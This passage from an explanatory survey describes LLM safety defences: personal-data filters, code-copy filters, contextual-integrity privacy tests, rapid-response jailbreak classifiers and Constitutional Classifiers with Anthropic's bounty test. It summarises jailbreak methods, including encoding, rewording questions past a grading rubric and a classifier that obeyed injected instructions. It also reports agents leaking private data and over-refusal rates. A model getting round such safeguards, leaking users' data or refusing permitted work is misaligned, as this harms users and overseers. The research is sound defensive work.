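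Refusal is therefore a poor measure of how private a model is. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would have found almost no memorisation and might have approved it for use with medical records. Nasr and colleagues argue that auditors also need the underlying model, which companies rarely provide. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examines the problem in newer systems, focusing on copyrighted books, whose memorisation has become an issue in lawsuits.

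Refusal is still useful because, unlike the other defences, it can respond to the purpose of a request. A model trained to recognise requests for a profile of a private person can decline to compile one, even if each fact in it is public and harmless by itself. As with any refusal, a jailbreak can bypass it.

### Filters that search for personal data

A filter on the answer can catch some of what the model fails to refuse. The simplest kind searches for patterns. Most payment card numbers have a fixed range of lengths and a final digit calculated from the others, so a short program can recognise them with few mistakes. Email addresses are also easy to recognise. Names are much harder because "Rose" and "Hunter" are also ordinary words. No pattern shows whether a street address belongs to a shop or a home.

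Developers therefore train classifiers for this task. *OpenAI Privacy Filter Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It labels every token in a text as background or as part of one of eight kinds of sensitive data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also labels where each item begins and ends. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that the filter doesn't, for example, remove only half a name. OpenAI intends the filter mainly for cleaning documents, logs and training data, but a developer could run the same kind of filter on a model's answers.

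On a large set of artificial examples, the filter had a recall of 98.1% and a precision of 96.8%, after OpenAI had corrected errors in the labels. On medical and legal questions from another dataset, recall fell to 79.5% and precision to 41.4%, partly because that dataset labels only details about the person asking as personal, while the filter also marks other people's. After further training on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, the filter reached about 96% on both measures. Like other classifiers, it is less accurate on text that differs from its training data, so a company should adapt it to its own documents.

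The filter depends heavily on nearby words. When a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before a phone number, it found 91.9% of the numbers, but without a clue it found only 31.8%. For passwords and other secrets, recall was 70.8% with a clue and 36.1% without. This is a problem for a filter that sees only the answer, because chatbots often reply to a short question with just the number. A filter that also reads the question has a better chance of catching it. With a clue in front, recall was higher in English (95.6%) than in the eleven other languages OpenAI tested (71.5% to 82.1%). OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss names that are rare in its training data.

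### Copied code and leaked keys

Programming assistants face the same problem with code. They learn from public repositories, whose licences may require credit or restrict reuse. In June 2022 GitHub gave users of its assistant, Copilot, an option to block suggestions that matched 150 or more characters of public code, not counting spaces and line breaks (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

The current version works similarly. According to GitHub, Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of every public repository on the site. Users can choose to discard matches or see them with a link to the original code and the name of its licence. Typically, under 1% of suggestions match. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code published elsewhere, so a suggestion without a match may still be a copy.

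Exact matching misses near copies because a single change breaks the match. If a 3,000-character program differs from the original in every hundredth character, the two are 99% identical but never match for 150 characters in a row. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found that Copilot's filter let through copies with renamed variables, different capital letters or small mistakes. Some appeared without any attempt to avoid the filter. They tested the 2022 version, but any filter that requires an exact match has the same weakness.

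To test whether a stricter filter would help, Ippolito and colleagues built one that checks each token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list, the model has to choose another. The list held sequences that occurred at least ten times in The Pile, which contains about 800 gigabytes of text. They compressed the list to 1.6 gigabytes, using a format that never misses a listed sequence but sometimes flags one that isn't listed.

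The filter blocked every listed sequence and made the output less similar to the training data, but some answers were still close copies. The model would change a word or a punctuation mark, then continue the memorised passage. When the researchers counted near copies in the output of unfiltered models, they found up to twice as much memorised text as exact matching had shown.

A filter could look for similar code instead of identical code, but someone would have to decide how much similarity to allow. Many programmers write almost the same few lines to sort a list or open a file. Ippolito and colleagues used a standard measure of textual overlap and warned that it could count innocent resemblance as copying and miss real copies.

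An API key is a password that lets one program use another company's service. Programmers sometimes publish one by accident along with their code, and a model may then memorise it. A user may also paste a key into a conversation. Nobody has a list of all valid keys, so a scanner looks for known key formats, long strings that seem random, and nearby words like "password".

These signs also fit many harmless strings, such as file checksums and the dummy keys in instruction manuals. OpenAI tested its filter on a collection of real code with labelled credentials. The filter found 96.5% of the tokens that belonged to genuine secrets, but a quarter of the tokens it marked did not belong to one. It was also poor at marking where a key began and ended. Keys in a new format are the most likely to be missed. Blocking a leaked key in one chatbot helps very little unless the owner also cancels it.

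### Judging who should receive what

A filter can detect a bank account number, but it can't determine from the number whether the person asking is the account holder. Researchers studying this problem usually start from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It defines privacy by whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. This depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it is shared. *Say Something Else* (2026) gives the example of a detail that someone might tell a close friend but that would be risky to tell a manager.

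Earlier tests found that models often get this wrong when they act for a user. According to the summary in *IDP-Bench* (2026), a 2024 test, PrivacyLens, turned privacy norms into short stories and then into tasks for an AI agent. Leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, and they often behaved differently when performing a task than when asked about it directly. For example, a model that can explain why a diagnosis is confidential may still put it in an email. A 2025 test, CIMemories, gave models artificial user profiles to remember, then set tasks that needed only some of the details. The models frequently disclosed sensitive details inappropriate to the task.

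*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tested disclosure in simulated conversations. One character held a piece of personal information, such as a Social Security number, bank account number or home address, and another character, who was entitled to it in only some scenarios, asked for it. Four language models each played the parts, and with every model the holder shared the information in all conversations with a rightful recipient. But the holders also disclosed it to people who weren't entitled to it, and did the same with less sensitive details, such as a birth date or marital status. The perfect result with rightful recipients is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that answers every request would achieve it too.

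The models in that study were playing fictional people, which may have made them less careful than they would be with a real user's data. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to take part and described the scenarios as attempts to obtain personal information. The researchers kept its answers separate because refusing to play a character is different from deciding, in character, whether to share information.

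One way to improve a model's judgement about what to share is to make it consider each detail before answering. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instructs the model to work out the purpose of the task and then decide whether sharing each personal detail it has is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. An assistant booking a medical appointment would pass on the patient's date of birth but not her salary. *Say Something Else* argues that the model should also consider how much the recipient needs to know. An employee's assistant could tell her manager that she is unavailable on Tuesday without mentioning her hospital visit.

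Both approaches depend on the model correctly identifying the recipient. It usually has only the text of the conversation to rely on, and anyone can claim to be the patient's doctor. Good judgement can prevent careless disclosure in ordinary use, but to stop a determined liar the developer also needs a check outside the conversation, such as a login that limits which records the model can open.

### When a filter withholds too much

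The strictest defences would also block much harmless information. A rule against giving anyone's date of birth would stop a chatbot from saying when a president was born, and a rule against home addresses would cover 10 Downing Street. OpenAI says its filter can wrongly remove public names and places. It has trained an internal version that separates private from public information and can therefore treat an official state residence differently from a private home. The standard version needs further training to apply a new policy.

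That distinction still leaves difficult cases. A politician's voting record is public and her medical history usually is not, though voters may have a legitimate interest in an illness that prevents her from doing the job. A local shopkeeper may be well known in one town and a private person everywhere else. A fixed list of public figures would misclassify some of these people and go out of date.

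OpenAI warns that in medical, legal and financial work, removing too much personal data may take away facts that a reviewer needs. A lawyer can't follow a witness statement if the filter has replaced every name with the same label. One remedy is to give each person a consistent substitute, such as "Witness A", but a reader who knows the case may still recognise them.

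## 2024 to 2025: retraining the classifier after each new attack

Early work on jailbreaks mostly looked for a defence that no attack could get past, but by 2024 attackers had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and quickly train the classifier to block each new kind and its likely variants. Antivirus makers have worked in much the same way for decades.

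Rapid response makes the classifier's task easier, because it only has to learn from a few examples of each new attack, whereas a fixed classifier has to recognise attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it also requires the developer to find those examples early enough that blocking the attack still matters.

### Learning an attack from one example

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, but not while it is writing the answer. This is realistic, because a person or a slow, costly program can't check text as fast as the model writes it.

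The developer starts with at least one successful example of an attack. A language model summarises how the example works, then writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues repeated this about 1,000 times per attack and called it jailbreak proliferation. Some of the generated prompts were useless because they strayed from the attack or the request. The researchers mixed the generated prompts with an equal number of harmless queries and fine-tuned the input classifier on the mixture. They then reset the threshold so that the system would refuse about as many queries as before.

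Peng and colleagues tested the method against six published attack techniques. Some hid a request inside another task or encoded it, and others built up to it over several turns. The researchers ran each technique on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defence could learn from the first set. The second set tested it on the same technique, and the third on an altered version, such as one with a different encoding. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2. One technique failed completely against Llama Guard 2 until the researchers added text telling the classifier how to judge the prompt. The classifier followed these instructions, a weakness that Inan and colleagues had warned about in the original Llama Guard.

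Fine-tuning the classifier was one of five methods in the comparison. Another used a language model to write text patterns that matched the attacks. A third trained a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning. The other two involved no training. One showed the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, and the other added a reminder to the user's prompt to steer the main model away from answering.

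Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each attack, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same techniques and by 93.6% on the altered versions, averaged over the three systems. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 if the attacker altered it. The text patterns cut success more than fifteenfold on the same techniques but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions, as expected of a method that depends on wording.

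The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues instead trained the classifier on copies of the one observed example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both tests. With variants from 1,000 generation attempts, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The training sets were the same size, so the benefit came from variety. The choice of model used to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, but the improvement was uneven.

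All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless queries, though fine-tuning did so only slightly. The test probably understates this effect of fine-tuning. The harmless queries used for training and testing all came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may partly have adapted the classifier to that collection. Moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, which probably took out many of the harmless queries most likely to be wrongly refused, such as requests for violent fiction.

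Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the method remained in use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists rapid response among the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat. It also reported that red teaming and a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. It said it had effective fixes for all of them.

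Whether a delay of days or weeks is acceptable depends on what an attacker can do in that time. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic was mainly concerned with biological weapons, and the experts it consulted expected a model to help mostly over long projects. An update might interrupt such a project, but it would come too late to stop an attacker who needed only one answer.

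### How a fixed classifier decays

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a classifier that nobody updates. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless queries were real conversations from WildChat, but most of the jailbreaks were closer to a simulation. About 3,000 came from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks, and the researchers used archived vote counts to estimate which prompts people would have been using each day. The other 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after much relabelling by hand. Most of the jailbreaks lacked a forbidden question, so the researchers added one.

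A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. That rate is still low, but it is more than 25 times higher than at the start, and the misses are likely to be among the newer jailbreaks that attackers would want to use. Real traffic might also be harder to classify, because each of the 76 prompts appears about 40 times on average with a different question attached, which gives the classifier many examples to learn from.

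Detection can fall much further when the style of attack changes abruptly. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama Guard 100 harmful prompts in plain language, then the same prompts in three disguises it had not seen in training. It caught 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts in the three disguises.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier regularly, but paying people to label every week's queries would be very expensive, so Piet and colleagues had the classifier label them. Each week, the current version labelled the new queries, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trained a new version to judge the following week's queries. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained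 one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels every week gave the same result.

Training the classifier on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new version of a jailbreak still resembles the old one, the classifier labels it correctly, and training on it makes the next version easier to recognise. The classifier needs to be good at the start and updated frequently, as the following shares of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3% show.

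| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Fixed classifier | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With only a week of human labels and monthly updates, self-labelling achieved almost nothing. It can even do harm, because any jailbreak the classifier misses enters the training data as a harmless query, and the next version learns to let it through. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier that started with one week of labels caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, but 97.5% with weekly retraining on its own labels.

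Piet and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by retraining only on the queries the classifier was least certain about. OpenAI had successfully used uncertain texts in 2022, but with correct labels supplied by people. Piet and colleagues used the classifier's own labels, which were most likely to be wrong for the uncertain queries. When they kept only the most uncertain half of the queries, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed classifier's share.

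Self-labelling also works poorly against completely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attack techniques unlike anything in their data. Among the attacks that obtained a harmful answer, the retrained classifier caught 14% from one technique and 10% from the other.

### Noticing a new attack

To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that tests what a prompt does, regardless of its style. If the main model gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question. The tool then attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the tool labels the prompt a general-purpose jailbreak.

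The tool caught 79% and 51% of the successful attacks from the two new techniques. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks, fewer than the retrained classifier did, and had a false positive rate of 1%. Because of these false positives, Piet and colleagues suggest using the tool to alert analysts instead of using it to retrain the classifier automatically. The tool also misses jailbreaks that work for only one question, because they fail with the other ten.

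Yang and colleagues built a classifier that looks for unfamiliar prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. If the prompt is far from both, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates a small part of the classifier. In the researchers' own tests, this method detected unfamiliar jailbreaks with an F1 score of 96.1%, and the classifier usually needed two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack.

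But a harmful request may look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation that its training had not covered. They reported that it never adapted because it detected nothing unusual about either. They were presenting a competing system, but their explanation is plausible, since plain text on a new topic need not look stranger than other plain text.

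Large developers use both people and software to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic says it checks conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate programs, pays for reports through its bug bounty, and works with companies that monitor public forums and black markets. Other companies can also report jailbreaks, as Amazon did before Anthropic retrained a classifier in 2026.

All these sources are better at finding attacks that many people use. An attacker who invents a jailbreak, keeps it private and uses it only a few times leaves very little evidence. Peng and colleagues showed that one example may be enough to train a classifier, but somebody still has to find that example among millions of conversations. Monitoring that links requests from the same account can help, unless the attacker uses several accounts.

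Automated systems can strengthen the bias towards common attacks. Ming and colleagues describe a system that groups similar unfamiliar conversations and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates its stores of known attacks at a chosen interval, such as weekly or monthly, partly by searching for public datasets and using their popularity as a rough guide to quality. Those datasets would not include private attacks, though the system also learns from its own results.

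### Faster updates and false positives

Ming and colleagues provide the most detailed account of rapid response in a commercial product. The Chinese company Sangfor has used their system since April 2026 to update a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier. Once staff confirm that a new threat has got past the classifier, they supply a description of it and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless, and another program checks the labels. The current classifier judges these texts, and the system keeps every text that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.

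Sangfor trains each new version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept, so it can discard a bad update completely. It releases the new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's older manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that generated the training examples performed poorly in that language. These are the company's own figures, although it has published the test sets for six of the threats.

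Fast retraining would be much less useful if every update blocked more harmless queries. Sangfor's system applies each new disguise to harmless requests too, so that the classifier learns to detect the harm rather than the disguise. For a new harmful topic, it writes harmless examples on the same topic. For example, it writes requests for advice on avoiding gambling to go with requests for help with running it.

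The results suggest that this works. Before the update for role-play attacks, Sangfor's classifier flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play prompts in the test. Afterwards it flagged 1.7% of them and caught about the same share of the harmful ones as before. For gambling, the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, while recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9%. The choice of harmless examples matters, however. When Ming and colleagues left all the easy texts out of the gambling update, the false positive rate was 8.8%.

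After six updates, the classifier's F1 had risen on most of six general safety tests and fallen by at most about a quarter of a point on the rest. This is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but small increases in false positives would be hard to see. If each weekly update wrongly blocked one more harmless query in 10,000, a test with a few thousand queries would probably not detect the change from one update, but after a year the classifier would be blocking about 5,200 more harmless queries per million. A developer can raise the threshold to reduce false positives, as Peng and colleagues did, but the classifier may then miss more attacks of other kinds.

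Removing the staff check at the start of each update would save Sangfor two hours, but Ming and colleagues keep it because an attacker might otherwise feed the system misleading examples and corrupt the next version. Piet and colleagues found no such corruption from self-labelled data, but they assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to get around it.

### Stored attacks and attackers who adapt

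Researchers usually test a defence by trying a stored collection of jailbreaks against it and counting how many succeed. If a classifier blocks 99 of 100, the measured attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker who discovers the one that works will use it every time, so that attacker's success rate may be close to 100%.

Stored attacks also tend to be old. They were written to get past earlier models, so a newer model may refuse them even without a classifier. The classifier may also have been trained on the same prompts, as Young suspected of Qwen3Guard. Even a new collection is limited because its attacks were chosen without seeing how this defence responds, whereas a real attacker can change a prompt after it fails.

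Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods adapted to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the reported attack success rates in most of the original tests were near zero. They argue that security differs from other uses of machine learning. A program that identifies animals in photographs is still useful if it fails on a few odd pictures, because nobody is choosing pictures to fool it. An attacker, however, looks for the inputs on which a defence fails, so a defence that withstands one attack may still be broken by another.

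The altered attacks in *Rapid Response* resemble what someone might try after a first jailbreak stopped working, and the classifier blocked most of them. But Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, so they didn't test the classifier against an attacker who was learning from its decisions. They say that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to exploit them. For example, an attacker might look for a disguise that the writing model can't imitate well, which is why one language defeated Sangfor's system.

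Tests on stored attacks are still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old gap, since they take few resources and are easy to repeat. Tests on unfamiliar datasets can also show how well a classifier performs when its traffic changes in ordinary ways. Fomin regards these tests and adaptive attacks as complementary checks to run before release.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They did not measure how quickly a developer could have noticed their attacks and retrained. To test rapid response directly, researchers would need to let attackers and a developer keep responding to each other, and measure how long each new jailbreak worked and how much an attacker obtained in that time.

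## January 2025: classifiers trained from written rules

In January 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a method that starts from a written description of what a model may and may not share, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. Rapid response, by contrast, starts from an attack that somebody has already noticed. Language models use the constitution to generate many requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, a developer edits the rules and generates new data, without waiting for users to ask about it. This is most useful for serious and very rare harms, such as attempts to make a chemical weapon, because even a large sample of user traffic would probably contain few examples.

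### From rules to training examples

The restricted part of the constitution that Anthropic published for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing and dispersing chemicals that an international treaty controls, and getting around suppliers' checks. The permitted part lists subjects such as school chemistry, cleaning products and common medicines, along with many that have nothing to do with chemistry.

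Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to write requests in every category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another model filtered out the refusals, which would otherwise have entered the training data as examples of harmful answers.

Language models then created more examples by changing the form of these ones but not their meaning. They translated and paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and varied the standing instructions that come before a conversation, sometimes combining several changes. Accuracy generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of change, used more training data, and made the classifiers larger.

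Anthropic also had a helpful-only model invent attacks. The model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden request from the earlier stages. For long conversations, it wrote an outline and then filled in each part. Many of these attacks got an answer to a milder question than the original request, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Anthropic therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the original request. It balanced the attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and these questions together made up less than 2% of the training data.

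Finally, the training data included ordinary harmless requests and answers. Anthropic collected these through contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

### Why the permitted rules matter

Training a classifier on examples generated from the permitted rules, as well as the restricted ones, improved its robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the permitted examples and keeping the ordinary conversations, which showed the classifier what normal traffic looks like but did not make up for the loss.

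Without examples of permitted chemistry, a classifier can do well in training by detecting chemistry of any kind, and the developer then needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking students' homework. Including those examples teaches the classifier a more precise boundary, which reduces false positives and allows a lower threshold that catches more attacks.

The permitted part includes plainly harmful requests, such as making a fake identity document, because the classifier has a narrow purpose and other safeguards have to deal with forgery. Without such examples, it might learn to detect bad intentions in general. Sharma and colleagues left out three groups of examples, one at a time: harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, harmless requests about chemistry, and harmless requests on other subjects. Performance fell each time, especially for the output classifier.

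Developers can also use the rules to correct mistakes. When an early classifier kept blocking one kind of harmless request, Anthropic could add a permitted category for it, generate examples and retrain. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the category, so a danger missing from the restricted rules will have few or no training examples.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

Sharma and colleagues put each request into a template that describes the task and trained the input classifier to predict the verdict as the next piece of text, much as Llama Guard does. They instead gave the output classifier an extra layer that scores every token of an answer. This was less accurate than predicting a verdict as text, but made it simpler to check the answer while the model was still writing. The classifier can also reuse most of its earlier computation when the next token arrives.

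For training, let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let T be the number of tokens in the answer, and let p_k be the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. The training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP − Σ [y ln p_k + (1 − y) ln(1 − p_k)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to k = T. The expression inside the sum is the usual classifier penalty, applied at every token. L_NTP is the ordinary language-model penalty for predicting the next token badly. It acts as a regulariser, discouraging the classifier from fitting the labelled examples too closely, and the constant λ sets its weight.

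Every token has the label of the whole answer, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A harmful answer may open with a polite sentence, whose tokens are then labelled 1, while similar openings in harmless answers are labelled 0. The classifier therefore does best by estimating how often such an opening leads to something harmful. Its estimate should become more confident as the answer goes on.

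The simplest choice for p_k is the score s_k that the classifier gives at token k. But a system that stops an answer can't take the decision back. If one score crosses the threshold, the user sees nothing more, even if all the later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used a cumulative maximum, the highest score so far:

p_k = max(s_1, …, s_k).

Suppose a four-token answer receives the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. (The numbers are invented, and a real answer would be much longer.) The cumulative maximum changes the last score to 0.9. If the answer is harmless, this raises the classifier's total penalty from about 3.7 to about 5.1, because the false alarm at the third token is penalised again at the fourth. If the answer is harmful, the penalty falls from about 4.1 to about 3.7, because the confident detection at the third token also counts at the fourth. Training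 thus discourages brief false alarms and does not penalise the classifier for becoming less certain after a correct detection.

The cumulative maximum has a drawback in training. At each position, only the highest score so far gets corrected, which can make learning unstable, particularly at the start when the scores mean very little. The solution was to change gradually from one method to the other:

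p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k).

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

An output classifier may detect a harmful answer but stop it too late. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took answers to about 10,000 jailbreak attempts on a later version of the system and cut each blocked answer off at the token where the output classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model flagged 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, as still containing harmful information. The rate is low, but an expert who lacked only one fact might find it in a fragment the model did not flag.

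The input classifier still has to catch prompts that ask the model to answer in a private code. In its January 2026 redesign, Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both the prompt and the response.

### The bounty test

Anthropic tested a prototype of the classifiers by offering people money to jailbreak it. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. About 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would do little damage if they became public, and told the participants how the system was built. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending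 on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in all.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six only by combining several reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question with half the detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so an attacker who needed only the easier kind of answer would do better than the overall result suggests.

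The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs. They divided time into blocks, counted the blocks in which each person sent at least one query, and used a survey of 69 participants to set the block length. This gave about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is a cautious reading of the lower end. Survey participants reported their own hours and may have overstated them. If the active participants put in all the estimated hours, they averaged about 26 each. The test is therefore good evidence about many people trying for a few days, but weaker evidence about one person trying for months.

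One report did appear to answer everything. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because they were testing the classifiers, which had worked. The distinction matters much less to a company running a public service, since the user gets the text either way. Anthropic's later plans treat jailbreaks caused by software faults as vulnerabilities.

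The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic had deliberately set the thresholds to favour robustness, and the bounty result shows that a very strict system can withstand a large group of motivated people.

### Grading by rubric

Anthropic judged whether a jailbreak had worked by how much useful detail the answer contained. It built a rubric for each question. A helpful-only model answered the question five times, and a language model listed the specific points in each answer, such as a temperature or a piece of equipment. Another prompt merged the five lists and kept the points that most of the answers shared. A language model then marked each submitted answer by counting how many of these points it covered.

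The pass mark was half the unguarded model's average score. On one 12-point rubric, the unguarded model averaged 9.2, so 5 points was enough to pass. Unlike real attackers, participants learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could revise a report once.

Participants soon found weaknesses in the rubric. In many of the best reports, they had reworded a question until it was about something innocent but technically similar, and the reply earned points for methods that the two subjects share. Other participants asked for very long answers, which covered more points. Sharma and colleagues read some of these submissions and concluded that they would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggested, so the number of successes is probably too high. But participants earned the same bounty for half the detail as for all of it, so they had no reason to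 improve an answer after it passed, and some jailbreaks may have been able to produce more detail.

This rewording also affects a later comparison, in which the researchers tried a random tenth of the bounty programme's prompts on several versions of the system. The helpful-only model gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them, because many no longer contained the original question. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%, so most of the protection against these prompts evidently came from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals.

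Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial answers would help an attacker with a long project. In their simple model, the project succeeds only if every step does, and a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best participant's results, they assumed that an attacker gets a full answer for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, so the chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over N steps, the classifiers multiply the attacker's chance of finishing by (0.77 / 0.95)^N. This reduces the chance by a factor of tens of thousands for a 50-step project, but by a factor of less than three for a five-step one.

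The difference between those two results is more informative than either number. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. In it, a failed step ends the project, whereas a real attacker could ask again or look elsewhere. The model still explains why Anthropic concentrates on long projects, and why the same classifiers would offer much weaker protection when an attacker needs only a few answers.

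### A later version with far fewer refusals

Anthropic then built a version that people could use. It greatly expanded the rules describing what is permitted, generated more training data with more kinds of rewriting, and reset the thresholds. It left out the machine-made attacks because the harmless questions that came with them were too close to the restricted categories and confused the classifiers. It also based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet. This version covered only chemical weapons.

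The researchers tested the classifiers with automated attacks on ten questions. They combined published jailbreaks, techniques from Anthropic's own red teaming, and changes such as translation and encoding, and discarded any prompt that failed on an unguarded model. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques not used in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of held-out attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. No single technique worked on all ten questions.

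An attempt counted as successful if it obtained about a quarter of the detail of an unguarded answer, so success was easier to achieve in this test than in the bounty. But the test used only stored prompts. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds to block as many attempts in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on false positives. This probably made little difference to the result, because there were only two thresholds to adjust.

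On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that this increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to measure it well or rule it out. On a service with a million conversations a day, the same increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

These refusals mainly affect people who work with chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes seem to happen at least partly because a small model can't tell advanced chemistry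 from dangerous chemistry.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computation. Most of this came from reading requests, because they averaged about 19,300 tokens in Anthropic's sample, presumably including attached documents and earlier parts of the conversation, while answers averaged only about 600. The researchers also tried asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text, with and without examples or step-by-step reasoning. All three versions blocked fewer attacks, refused more harmless traffic and cost more than the trained classifiers.

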